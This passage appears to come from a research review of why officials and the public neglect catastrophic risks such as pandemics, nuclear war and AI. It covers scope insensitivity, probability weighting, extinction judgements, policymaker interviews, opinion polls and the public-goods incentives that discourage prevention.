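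Another defender, Michael Hanemann, pointed out that the Atlanta questionnaires also described the deaths as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population. A shopper who wanted to know whether the population was in danger had little reason to pay more to prevent the largest number of deaths. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, Carson (1997) accepts that surveys can produce answers that are insensitive to scope but blames poor design. For example, respondents may doubt that anyone will carry out the plan, or disbelieve the description. If one survey proposes buying a habitat to protect five species, and another proposes buying the same habitat to protect two of them, respondents to either survey may reasonably assume that the purchase would protect all five.

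Carson also checked Kahneman's earlier claim that people in Toronto would pay only slightly more to protect the fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in the lakes of one small district. He read the amounts off Kahneman's graph and found that people would pay about 50% more, and he also found that Kahneman had never published a statistical test. Carson then collected over 30 tests that used separate groups of respondents. The two he gave most weight to were large face-to-face surveys with extensive visual aids, and both clearly contradicted the idea that people ignore size.

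To pass such a test, however, people need only offer more money for a larger benefit. Carson stresses that economic theory doesn't say how much more. That is reasonable for birds and lakes, because household budgets also limit what people can pay. Scaling up the $80 in proportion would have meant offering $8,000 for nets. The expected-loss standard is stricter, because ten times as many deaths count as ten times the loss. Answers that are 50% higher for a whole province than for one district would pass the first test but fall far short of this standard. More recent results are mixed even on the first test. In *Diagnosing insensitivity to scope in contingent valuation* (2020), Lopes and Kipperberg asked Norwegians what they would pay to prevent Arctic oil spills of four different sizes. The baseline analysis found a clear difference only in comparisons involving the very large spill.

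### Small probabilities that look large

In 1979 Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered 72 people a choice between losing 5 Israeli pounds for certain and taking a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000. The expected loss is the same, but 83% chose the certain loss, as people do when they buy insurance. The two psychologists built this into prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. In the theory, people don't multiply an outcome by its probability. They multiply it by a decision weight, which for small probabilities is too high. A version from 1992 gives the weight as

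w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where p is the probability and γ sets how strongly the curve bends. For losses, Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.69. A 1% chance of loss then counts as about 4%, and a 90% chance counts as about 77%.

Tversky and Kahneman fitted the same formula to the choices of 25 graduate students, and none of the probabilities was below 1%. Applied to a chance of 1 in a million, the formula gives about 72 in a million, which would mean that people worry far too much about very rare catastrophes. *Insurance and Probability Weighting Functions* (al-Nowaihi and Dhami, 2009) shows why the formula fails at very low probabilities. People who followed it would buy full insurance against any loss that was improbable enough, even at a bad price, and real people don't. The paper cites evidence that people overweight low probabilities but ignore extremely low ones. Kahneman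 and Tversky had already written in 1979 that people either ignore or overweight highly unlikely events, and that the weights are not well-behaved near zero.

Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the original choices in 2020 with 4,098 people in 19 countries and reproduced the results for 94% of the items, though some effects were weaker. This is good evidence about how people treat a stated chance of 1 in 1,000, but it doesn't help much with chances of 1 in a million or chances that people have to estimate themselves.

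Ralph Hertwig and colleagues examined the second case in 2004. They told 50 students the odds of various gambles. Another 50 learned about the odds by drawing outcomes from two unmarked decks on a computer, as many times as they liked, before making one choice that counted. In one problem, the options were a certain loss of 3 and a 1-in-10 chance of losing 32. Among the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who sampled.

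Part of the reason is that the students drew too few cards to reliably see the rare disaster. They typically made about 15 draws, or about seven from each deck, and someone who draws seven times from a deck with a 1-in-10 chance of disaster on each draw has a 48% chance of never seeing one. A later meta-analysis by Dirk Wulff and colleagues confirmed the gap between described and experienced risks, but found that it was on average much smaller than in the first study.

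The results on described risks may not be the only ones that apply to civilisational catastrophe. Nobody can learn its probability by sampling, but officials do have experience of a sort, because they have lived through years without one. If a disaster has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, an official who works for 50 years has about a 95% chance of never seeing it. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, note evidence that people can disregard a stated probability once they have experience to go on. They study a simple remedy, stating the risk over a longer period. A risk of 1 in 1,000 a year is about 9.5% over a century.

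### Insurance bids

Averages can hide a split in how people treat rare events. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for low-probability hazards*, had people bid real money for insurance against losing $4, with probabilities from 1% to 90%. At most probabilities the average bid was close to the expected loss. At 1%, where the expected loss was four cents, some people bid nothing and others bid far more than four cents. When the experimenters raised the loss to $40 and kept the probability at 1%, bidders were still split this way after 50 rounds.

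It is hard to say whether people overweight or underweight rare risks when their bids for protection are split. If half of a group bids nothing and the other half bids five times the expected loss, the average bid is two and a half times the expected loss, although half the group has no protection. Such a group's response to a shared danger depends on how it makes decisions. A fund that collected everyone's bids would have plenty of money, while a vote on whether to pay anything would be close.

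A loss of $40 is trivial and 1% is not very rare, but *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* describes an experiment that found the same split with large sums and very small probabilities. Many people again refused to pay anything, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the experimenters left the probability vague, fewer people paid nothing and the rest offered more. Uncertainty made people more cautious in this experiment, which counts against the view that governments neglect technological risks because the probabilities are uncertain.

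*Preference for insuring against probable small losses*, an older insurance study, may explain why some people bid nothing. It suggests that people may refuse to protect themselves against any loss whose probability falls below some threshold. Such people won't respond to a larger death toll, because they never consider the event at all. Telling them the probability might work, and so might stating the risk over a longer period, if that raises the probability above the threshold.

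### Parfit's three outcomes

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked his readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the larger difference was between peace and the first war. He himself thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second would end human history.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested his prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They replaced the wars with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the smaller death toll to 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said whether the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dead was greater than the difference between 80% and 100% dead. Participants who judged the second difference greater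 found extinction uniquely bad.

Parfit was right about most people. Of the 257 British participants who saw the plain version, 213 gave the expected ranking. Only 50 of those 213 (23%) found extinction uniquely bad.

Other participants saw one of four altered versions. In the first, the victims were zebras. In the second, the catastrophe sterilised people without killing anyone. The third reminded participants to think about the long-term consequences, explaining that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and go on to a long future. The fourth described that future as free of war, crime and depression, and better than today in every conceivable way. Schubert and his colleagues repeated the original and all four altered versions with 855 Americans, and two of the five with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause. The table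 gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad among those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

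Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and forget the future. This focus makes the two catastrophes look similar, and the zebra and sterility versions should both weaken it. The pattern is consistent across the samples, except that the sterility version did not differ significantly from the plain one in the United States. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were also somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad.

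It is less clear that the majority made a mistake. With eight billion people alive, the first difference is 6.4 billion deaths and the second is 1.6 billion. Someone who counts only people now alive should judge the first difference greater, and an economist using the ordinary value of a statistical life would too. The majority underweights extinction only by a standard that gives future generations considerable weight.

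Another problem is that the plain version doesn't specify whether the surviving 20% recover. A participant who expected them to live in permanent misery could care a great deal about the future and still see little difference between the two catastrophes. Recovery is possible in the reminder and happens in the last version, so some of the increase may reflect a new belief about recovery. The reminder also had "the long-term consequences" in bold, from which participants may have guessed what answer the researchers hoped for.

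The 71 people devoted to existential risk were recruited through an effective altruism newsletter and related social media groups, where Parfit's argument circulates. We therefore can't tell from their answers whether they took up the cause because they already held his view or learned it through their involvement.

### Priorities that do not move

Participants in these studies do not dismiss extinction. In a separate survey of 183 Americans by Schubert and his colleagues, 78% called it bad, and on average people rated work to prevent it as somewhat more important than other areas of government, such as education and health care. But Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* that the form of the question matters a great deal. Of 185 Americans asked whether reducing the risk of extinction should be society's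 very highest priority, 63% agreed, but when another 251 ranked it among eight issues, it came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

People said the chance of extinction would have to be much higher than they estimated before they would put preventing it first, so low estimates of the danger don't explain why they didn't. In the American sample, the median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, and the median threshold for putting it first was 30%. In a Chinese sample of 143, the medians were 15% and 40%.

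The 30% threshold is far above the 1% risk at which some cost-benefit calculations justify spending large sums. The two are consistent, because a measure can be worth its cost without being the top priority. If the risk is 5%, the American participants' median estimate, the expected loss is about 17 million American lives over the century, or 171,000 a year, which is close to the number who die of strokes. Someone who accepts that figure and cares mainly about people now alive could reasonably put health care first.

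Coleman and his colleagues then tried to change people's answers. They asked half of a new sample of 1,000 Americans to imagine a danger to a city of a million people, and to say how likely it would have to be before reducing it became the top priority. This half then gave a median threshold of 9.5% for human extinction, compared with 20% in the other half. But the two halves had practically the same priorities when they divided limited resources between extinction and five current issues.

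In the other experiment, half of the 568 participants received 10 to 15 minutes of training in how to multiply the probability of an event by its consequences. Of those trained, 85% got at least two of three practice problems right. The training did not change their priorities, but it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%, so fewer of them thought extinction was likely enough to be the top priority.

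Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, though they also allow that participants may have been weighing probability and harm all along. The stated probabilities are not firm, because a lesson in arithmetic more than halved the median although it contained no new information about pandemics or nuclear weapons. It would therefore be unwise to treat the 5% in the first survey as a settled belief whose implications people missed. The survey questions were also about extinction in general, and people might respond differently to a single concrete danger.

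### Dread and novelty

Cass Sunstein has argued since 2002 that strong emotion produces probability neglect, which would make people spend too much on vivid catastrophes. He relies partly on an experiment in which Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked students what they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The typical student would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of the shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. For a $20 fine, the amounts were $1 and $18. Sunstein himself asked law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. When the risk was ten times greater, the average offer was less than three times as high, and the difference was smaller still when he described the cancer in gruesome detail.

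Emotion may not be the whole explanation. Peter McGraw and colleagues argued in 2010 that people can easily combine a probability with a sum of money but struggle to combine it with anything else, so they respond weakly to the odds of an electric shock even when they feel little fear. Whatever the cause, ignoring probability can lead to too much concern as well as too little. A government that reacts the same way to a 1 in 100 chance of an engineered pandemic as to a 1 in a million chance will do too little about the first or too much about the second.

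New technologies often frighten people more than experts think they should. Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power first, while experts ranked it twentieth. People gave high ratings to risks they found dreadful or poorly understood. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, applies this to artificial intelligence in *AI could possibly end humanity* (2026), a New York Times article by Broad and Metz. "We tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones," he says, adding that AI causes great concern because people neither understand it nor feel in control of it.

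Hammitt's remark is close to the opposite of Rees's complaint that people ignore whatever has never happened. It is an expert's summary, not a new experiment, but studies of named technologies support it better than they support Rees's claim. The two views can be partly reconciled, because people may fear nuclear power or AI in general and still give little thought to a particular outcome, such as extinction.

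Rees's side of the argument usually appeals to availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In studies from the 1970s, people thought that tornadoes killed more Americans than asthma, although asthma killed about twenty times as many. Since no one can remember an extinction, the same habit should make extinction seem improbable. But Davies and Roy-Stang (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, point out that availability can also make the danger seem greater, for instance to someone who has just watched a film about killer robots. Because the effect can go either way, it predicts very little until somebody measures what people have in mind. Some of the classic evidence for availability also hasn't held up. Tversky and Kahneman found in 1973 that people overestimated how often certain letters begin a word,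 supposedly because such words are easier to recall. When Peter Sedlmeier and colleagues used a wider range of letters in 1998, the errors didn't follow that pattern.

Optimism bias is an even weaker explanation. In the best-known study, from 1980, Neil Weinstein asked 258 students to compare their own chances of 42 events with those of their classmates. On average, they rated their chances as higher for good events and lower for bad ones. Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn later showed that accurate answers can produce the same result. If 5% of a class will get some disease and everyone knows who, 95% will correctly say that their own risk is below average. The test also can't be used for extinction, because everyone in the class faces the same risk.

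### Officials and programme impact

Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, recruited 191 US federal employees whose work involves evidence about programmes, rather than students or online volunteers, who don't write budgets. The employees came from 22 agencies, and their most common pay grade was the second highest of fifteen.

Each official read about six invented programmes, such as community care for people with Alzheimer's disease. For each one, they chose the highest cost at which it would still be worth funding, from options ranging from under $1,000 to $1 billion. Toma and Bell varied how many people a programme reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether the reported result was the final goal or a step towards it. From these they calculated the programme's impact in person-years. Suppose a programme reaches a million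 people and raises the share who click on an advertisement by 10 percentage points, and one in 100 of those extra clicks leads someone to join a health group for a year. The impact is 1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 1,000 person-years. The best version of each programme had 1,000 times the impact of the worst.

The main result is an elasticity, the percentage by which the valuation rises when impact rises by 1%. An elasticity of 1 would mean that 1,000 times the impact gets 1,000 times the money. The officials' elasticity was 0.33, which means that 1,000 times the impact gets only about ten times the money. A sample of 500 members of the public had an elasticity of 0.21, or about four times the money. (The answers about birds in Atlanta imply roughly 0.02, though the task was very different.)

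The officials responded most to how long the effects lasted and less to the number of people, with an elasticity of 0.24. At that rate, Ines Moreau, the invented official with the biosecurity budget, would value protection against a pandemic that kills a hundred million people about nine times as much as protection against an equally likely outbreak that kills ten thousand, even though the expected loss is ten thousand times as large. This extrapolates well beyond the range that Toma and Bell tested.

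An elasticity below 1 may reflect officials' values rather than an error, since they may value launching a programme for its own sake or care about who benefits. Toma and Bell therefore tested two aids that added no facts about a programme's impact. One showed two versions of the same programme side by side, and the other converted each total cost into an annual cost per person helped. The first raised the elasticity to about 0.59 and the second to about 0.53, so a programme with 1,000 times the impact got about 60 times the money with the first aid and 40 times with the second. If the low elasticity had come only from the officials' values, the aids should not have changed it. Officials who felt surer of their answers were also more sensitive to impact, which fits the idea that officials found it difficult to convert impact into an amount of money.

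It is uncertain whether experience makes policymakers more sensitive to impact. The October 2022 draft of the study reports a strong link between sensitivity and experience of similar decisions, but the World Bank's summary, *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?*, reports no link between sensitivity and experience of evaluation.

Only 13% of those invited finished the survey, and each official made just two judgements without an aid. Toma and Bell also presented the facts about impact more clearly than most briefings do, so officials may be less sensitive to impact in their real work. The larger limitation for civilisational risk is that the programmes had stated effects on ordinary problems, so no official had to weigh a small probability such as 1 in 1,000.

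### From one official to a ministry

*What policymakers want* (2026) is a more recent experiment that comes a little closer to an actual decision. Participants see tables of evidence on two programmes and say which, if either, they would recommend for a pilot or for full implementation. The researchers vary features such as the programme's cost and the size and method of its evaluation. The tables show the programmes side by side, an arrangement that made Toma and Bell's officials more sensitive. However, participants still answer alone, without having to persuade a minister or risk losing money.

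A ministry can also correct errors that its staff would make alone. If its analysts have to use a fixed value of a statistical life, twice as many deaths always count twice as much, even if the analyst would have paid the same $80 to save any number of birds. But the rule helps only once somebody has decided to analyse the risk, and it does not stop a minister from treating a benefit of $500 billion much like one of $5 billion. Individual judgement therefore has most influence over which risks an office studies and what it does with the results.

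Companies may have less protection of this sort. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that psychological biases are strongest, and market discipline weakest, for catastrophic accidents that harm people other than a firm's customers. He expects overconfidence and availability bias to be common among AI developers, whose industry is young and has many venture-funded start-ups. He proposes a carefully designed insurance mandate, partly because insurers have their own money at stake when they judge the risk. His argument rests on economic theory and past cases, not on experiments with the people who run these firms.

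## Interviews and surveys: what policymakers and the public say

The officials in Toma and Bell's experiment put a price on programmes that were already designed. Experiments like this can't explain why a government has no programme at all against some catastrophe. The people who would have to start one may know why, and a few researchers have asked them.

### Sixteen interviews

*Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) reports on interviews with 16 people who work on policy for artificial intelligence or biotechnology. Some were civil servants working for the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others came from civil society groups and private companies. The researchers started with contacts they trusted and organisations they approached directly, then found more people through those they had met, which gave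 them access to some very senior officials.

The interviews ran from late 2019 through 2020, so some took place before Covid-19 and some during it. Each lasted 30 to 80 minutes. Nathan and Hyams asked about the person's work, the dangers of technology over the next 50 to 100 years, how well governments deal with those dangers, and what prevents them from doing better. They labelled the ideas that came up in the transcripts and grouped the labels into four themes, which they call scepticism, realism, influence and governance outside government. They did not set out to test a hypothesis.

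Some interviewees doubted that existing arrangements would cope with a crisis. In early 2020, a UN policy lead on health security said, "If a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late." Someone who writes AI policy was not sure what the international response to a big AI crisis would be. Several people thought governments would act only after a disaster. In late 2019, a senior adviser said the United States had changed its thinking about security only after the September 2001 attacks, and feared that the world would treat pandemics the same way.

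Nathan and Hyams use "realism" to mean the interviewees' sense of how power and money limit what anyone can do. If Britain or the United States makes something that every country needs in an emergency, its politicians will serve their own citizens first, whatever agreements they have signed. An epidemiologist said that public health agencies struggle to get steady funding because budget holders see each emergency as unpredictable. An international civil servant said that staff at the World Bank and the World Health Organization respond to member states, the news cycle and rival agencies, and have little incentive to look at risk. Other interviewees thought that this made policy sound too much like a contest of interests. One of them blamed a lack of time, and compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs".

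On influence, interviewees described getting something done despite the obstacles, often by choosing the right words. One said that a health official who asks a finance ministry for money for "preparedness" will be asked what that means and what return it brings, and the term has no standard definition. Another persuaded a senior aide to a member of Congress that some aspects of catastrophic risk deserved more attention, although the member, according to the interviewee, "doesn't really actually care or understand these issues". The interviewee and the aide changed a small piece of wording in a directive, and a significant amount of money went to research on the ethics of the subject.

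The interviewees were most hopeful about governance outside government, such as codes of conduct for scientists, technical standards, and pressure from funders, insurers and pension funds. The obstacle is that work on problems such as the safety of biological research rarely leads to profit or tenure. The director of one organisation added that a country with strict rules may just drive businesses to a country without them.

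Nathan and Hyams's list of obstacles includes short-term incentives, topics dropped from overloaded agendas, differences in professional language, and economic and military competition between states, but not ignorance. The interviewees sound like the version of Ines Moreau who wants to sign the DNA screening proposal but whose minister faces an election. Nathan and Hyams compare them with senior decision makers on climate change, who mostly accept the science but still do not act decisively.

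These interviews don't show that policymakers in general know about the risks. All 16 people had jobs that covered AI or biotechnology, so they were much more likely than most officials to know about them. The member of Congress with the persuadable aide did not, according to the interviewee. Nathan and Hyams don't generalise from the interviews in this way either. They argue that reforms which threaten powerful interests will need support from politicians or voters, and that this requires wider awareness of the danger.

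Interviews are also a poor way to find errors of judgement. The participants named no new individual-level obstacles, but people asked why a system fails seldom say that they themselves misjudge probabilities. Probably none of the officials Toma and Bell studied would have mentioned their own weak response to impact in an interview.

Nathan and Hyams say that 16 interviewees can't support general claims about policymakers. How they were recruited is probably a bigger problem than how few there were. They knew the researchers, or knew someone who did, and were willing to spend an hour discussing global catastrophe, so they may well be more worried about it than their colleagues are. Still, not all of them worked directly on catastrophic threats, and those who dealt with specific current problems talked less about power politics and more about what they could fix soon.

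### Words that frighten generals

The interviewees disagreed about what to call the subject. One said that talk of "global catastrophic risk" scares senior leaders and seems "too far out" to professional risk managers, and suggested "tail end risk mitigation" as closer to terms they already use. Another, a former civil servant, wanted to make the alarming words respectable, and hoped that in three to five years it would be possible to tell a four-star general about working on existential risk without being looked at "like I'm a doomsday prepper".

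Nathan and Hyams think familiar technical language is more likely to persuade a ministry, while more sweeping language may help rouse the public. This is plausible, but it rests on what the interviewees believe about their audiences, and nobody in the study tested either kind of language on an audience.

Avoiding alarming words also has a drawback, because an official who has only ever heard of tail-end risk mitigation may not realise that anyone fears the end of civilisation. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (Segerie, 2026) gives an example from AI policy. About ten civil society organisations, most of which had signed a public call for "red lines" on AI, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation. They feared that naming a risk high officials didn't believe in would lead those officials to dismiss the whole letter, so the final text names none, not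 even cyberattacks. Segerie's think tank, CeSIA, took two weeks to decide not to sign. CeSIA had also removed the page about risks from its own website to look more institutional, which Segerie now regards as an error.

### An advocate's meetings

Charbel-Raphael Segerie has spent two years trying to persuade European and international officials that advanced AI could escape human control. He sorts policymakers into levels. Those at Level 0 know that serious people think there is a big problem, those at Level 1 believe them, those at Level 2 push for safety measures, and those at Level 3 keep pushing when it requires sacrifice or is lonely. He writes that his median meeting with a senior policymaker begins below Level 0, with the policymaker unaware that serious people see a big problem. His rough estimate is that at least a third of the policymakers he has met at international forums are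 below Level 0.

Segerie is an interested party, since he wants funders to move money from research to advocacy and CeSIA does advocacy. He tells readers to discount his testimony accordingly. He reports that 40 current members of Congress, about 7% of the total, have publicly discussed highly capable AI or the loss of control over it, up from a handful in early 2023. He also says the number doubles roughly every five and a half months. That rate can't have held since early 2023, or the number would now be several hundred.

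Segerie's best publicly checkable evidence comes from 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI governance. The word "cyber" appears in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. Word counts can miss submissions that express the same worry differently, and Segerie has since added that about 7% raise some concern about losing control of AI. Fewer than 1% explicitly mention extinction or human disempowerment. But organisations wrote these submissions, and some may have kept quiet about such risks for the same reasons as the ten that named no risk.

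Segerie's account is largely compatible with Nathan and Hyams's. Nathan and Hyams interviewed specialists, whereas Segerie often meets people with much wider duties. Their interviewees also had pandemics in mind as well as AI, and an official can know a great deal about pandemics without having heard that anyone fears an AI takeover. More importantly, an overloaded agenda helps keep people ignorant. A legislator with too little time will not read a long paper about superintelligence, and a researcher who asks her about it will record that she didn't know.

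They disagree more about what would help. Segerie thinks the main reason influential policymakers aren't worried is that most have never had a serious conversation about the subject, so he wants many more conversations. Nathan and Hyams would expect conversations to help with a topic that has been overlooked almost by accident, but to achieve much less where a government fears falling behind a rival. One of Segerie's own examples supports them. Screening synthetic DNA orders is fairly cheap, and campaigners have asked for it for years. The American government evidently knows about the problem, because its AI Action Plan mentions screening, but screening is still not mandatory.

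Other advocates have had different experiences. In a forum comment, Segerie quotes another writer who finds that the next question is almost always "what do you propose to do about this?" and hardly ever whether the problem is real. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, reports that his campaign group, ControlAI, briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 have supported its campaign on superintelligence, extinction risk and binding regulation. If so many gave their support after a briefing, they may have held back partly for lack of information. But the group reaches politicians through cold emails, so it briefs only those who answer, and the House of Commons alone has 650 members. Adding her name to a campaign also requires very little of a politician, and it doesn't show that she would give up anything else for the cause.

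These figures are about the closest advocates have come to a survey of legislators, but they are still tallies kept by people arguing for a position. A random sample of officials would be much better evidence. Interviewers would need to ask them, in this order, what they had heard about each risk, how likely they thought it was, and what stopped them from acting.

### A hundred dangers, two at a time

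The data on the public are much better. In *Priorities for Preventive Action*, Friedman (2019) tests the assumption behind most awareness campaigns that people would give a danger higher priority if they knew how much harm it does. He listed 100 risks to life, including all 69 that killed at least 1,000 Americans in 2015 and rarer dangers from books about catastrophe, such as nuclear war, asteroids and artificial intelligence.

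Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, had 3,000 Americans compare the risks in random pairs. He asked which of the two killed more Americans the previous year, which is more unfair to the people it harms, which the federal government bears more responsibility for reducing, and which it should spend more money on. Each person made 60 comparisons, and a risk's score on a question is the share of its pairings in which people chose it. This method prevents people from calling everything a top priority, but it can't show whether they overestimate all dangers at once.

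Respondents knew which risks kill more people. They got 72% of the comparisons of deaths right, and their scores correlated at 0.82 with the log of actual deaths. But this knowledge had little to do with how they wanted to spend public money. With the other factors held constant, a risk that won 10 percentage points more of the comparisons on unfairness won about 4 points more of those on spending. The same increase for government responsibility went with a gain of about 3 points on spending, and for harm with a gain of only 1 point, which could be due to chance. The pattern was similar for Republicans and Democrats, and for people with more and less education.

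For example, people ranked terrorism third for spending but only 51st for deaths, close to tornadoes and bicycle accidents. They understood that it killed relatively few people, but they thought it was exceptionally unfair to its victims and that government had a special duty to prevent it. Friedman concludes that anyone who wants to change such priorities will have to argue about values, because correcting people's factual beliefs won't work.

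His evidence is correlational, and he acknowledges that people may cite fairness and responsibility to defend spending they favour for other reasons. A bigger problem for civilisational risk is that his analysis measures harm over the previous year, when nuclear war killed nobody. His question about which risk could do more harm to Americans in a particularly disastrous year is a better test. The table gives the public's rankings, from 1 (highest) to 100, for a few of the risks.

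| Risk | Spending priority | Deaths last year | Unfairness to victims | Government responsibility | Harm in a disastrous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 2 | 3 | 17 | 36 | 1 |
| Terrorism | 3 | 51 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Biological terrorism | 14 | 85 | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| Nuclear war | 21 | 98 | 11 | 1 | 5 |
| Pandemics | 37 | 82 | 15 | 19 | 22 |
| Climate change | 38 | 89 | 78 | 28 | 61 |
| Artificial intelligence | 88 | 96 | 93 | 69 | 97 |
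| Asteroid collision | 97 | 99 | 94 | 83 | 85 |

The public looks less well informed about catastrophes. Respondents ranked heart disease first and nuclear war fifth, although a full nuclear war could kill many times more Americans in a year than heart disease does. They ranked an asteroid collision below falls, perhaps because they allowed for how unlikely a collision is, even though the question was about a disastrous year. Either way, the high correlation for ordinary deaths doesn't carry over to catastrophes.

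However, people ranked both biological terrorism and nuclear war above strokes for spending, which doesn't fit a general neglect of catastrophe. Strokes came 35th and kill well over 100,000 Americans a year. Rees's complaint that people ignore whatever has never happened fits asteroids and AI far better than nuclear war. People also treated responsibility and money as separate questions, ranking nuclear war first for the government's duty to protect them and 21st for spending.

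Artificial intelligence ranked low on every measure in Friedman's survey. Americans thought it could do less harm in a disastrous year than bicycle accidents or choking, so the low priority they gave it may after all have reflected their beliefs about the danger. Friedman ran the survey before ChatGPT was released, and Americans might well answer differently today.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, also find that beliefs matter more than values in arguments about AI and extinction. They used language models to break down what guests said on the Lex Fridman podcast into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. On extinction, the optimists and pessimists differed mainly over forecasts and causal claims. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now,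 but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

Podcast guests are not policymakers, and the arguments people make in public may differ from their private reasons. The result is compatible with Friedman's, since he explains why people rank terrorism above falls, while Koçak and her colleagues explain why people disagree about a single danger. A voter could accept every pessimistic forecast about AI and still think that preventing the harm is not the government's job.

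### Concern and rank

Opinion about AI has moved since Friedman's survey, though pollsters ask about different things. Since December 2022, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who are more concerned rose from 38% in that first survey to 52% by August 2023. It has barely changed since, and was again 52% in June 2026, when 9% were more excited. On another question, 71% now expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

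Neither question mentions catastrophe. Someone who is tired of chatbots on customer service lines would count as concerned in the first one.

Answers to questions about extinction depend heavily on wording. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 American citizens which items on a list, if any, were "the most likely to cause human extinction", and let them pick up to three. 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. These figures rank the threats but don't show how likely respondents thought extinction was, since someone who thinks humanity will almost certainly last another million years could still choose nuclear war.

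In an earlier poll, YouGov changed its questions to avoid assuming that AI could end humanity. It first asked how likely this was, then asked only people who hadn't called it impossible how concerned they were. It also listed AI alongside eight other possible causes. Without such precautions, a pollster who asks how worried people are about AI wiping out humanity partly measures how readily they accept that it could.

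A poll of 3,008 registered voters from early summer 2026 shows most clearly that people can think a risk is serious without ranking it above other issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, while 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. 25% of all respondents thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

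So only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and put AI among their top two issues. That is about 7% of those who expected extinction (approximate because of rounding), hardly more than the share among all voters. About two-thirds of the voters who did choose AI as a top issue didn't think it was likely to cause extinction. Presumably they had something else in mind, such as jobs. A candidate who promises to protect jobs from AI may therefore appeal to more of these voters than one who promises to prevent extinction.

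This gap resembles the one that Coleman and his colleagues found. Voters may not care about extinction, but they may also expect it in some distant century or think that no government can prevent it. If they think it can't be prevented, Friedman would expect them to give it low priority however likely they thought it was. A limit of two issues also leaves little room for anything besides prices, health care or immigration.

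Or voters may not fully believe that extinction is likely when they say so. A person who truly thought that AI would probably kill her children would be unlikely to put another issue first, and saying "likely" to a pollster commits her to nothing. If beliefs about AI are as easy to change as the estimates that Coleman's volunteers revised after a lesson in arithmetic, a politician who sees that a large share of voters call extinction likely has little idea how many would support her if she raised their taxes to prevent it.

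## Public records: elections, budgets and past disasters

Votes and budgets are stronger evidence than poll answers, because a government that pays for prevention has to give up something else. We can also use these records to test an argument from economists and political scientists that officials may fully understand a danger and still do little about it, because those who pay for protection get only a small part of the benefit.

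### Who pays and who gains

Protection from a global catastrophe is a public good: everyone benefits from it, including people who paid nothing. In a world of twenty equal countries, a programme against engineered pandemics might cost $10 billion and reduce the world's expected loss by $50 billion. Each country would get only $2.5 billion of the benefit, so none would gain by paying for the programme alone. If all twenty shared the cost equally, each would pay $0.5 billion, but any one of them would do better to drop out and let the other nineteen pay. If enough governments reason this way, the programme never starts.

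A treaty could hold every country to its share, but the benefit may still come too late for the politicians who sign it. Suppose the $2.5 billion benefit arrives evenly over 50 years. A leader in office for four years would see only $0.2 billion of it, or 8%, but the full $0.5 billion cost. If she counts only her own term, she will refuse the deal, even though her country would eventually get back five times what it pays.

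Writing about the Indian Ocean tsunami in Project Syndicate's *Coping with catastrophic risks*, Richard Posner argued that a politician who takes no precautions against a once-in-a-century disaster will probably have left office before anyone can blame him. Such a disaster can happen at any time, but it probably won't happen in the next few years. If the yearly chance is 1%, he has a 96% chance of getting through a four-year term without one. Posner's *Public policy towards catastrophe* (2008) gives the example of New Orleans, where the Army Corps of Engineers had estimated the yearly chance of a flood like the one in 2005 at 0.33%. At that rate, the chance of a flood is almost 10% over thirty years but only about 1.3% over a presidential term.

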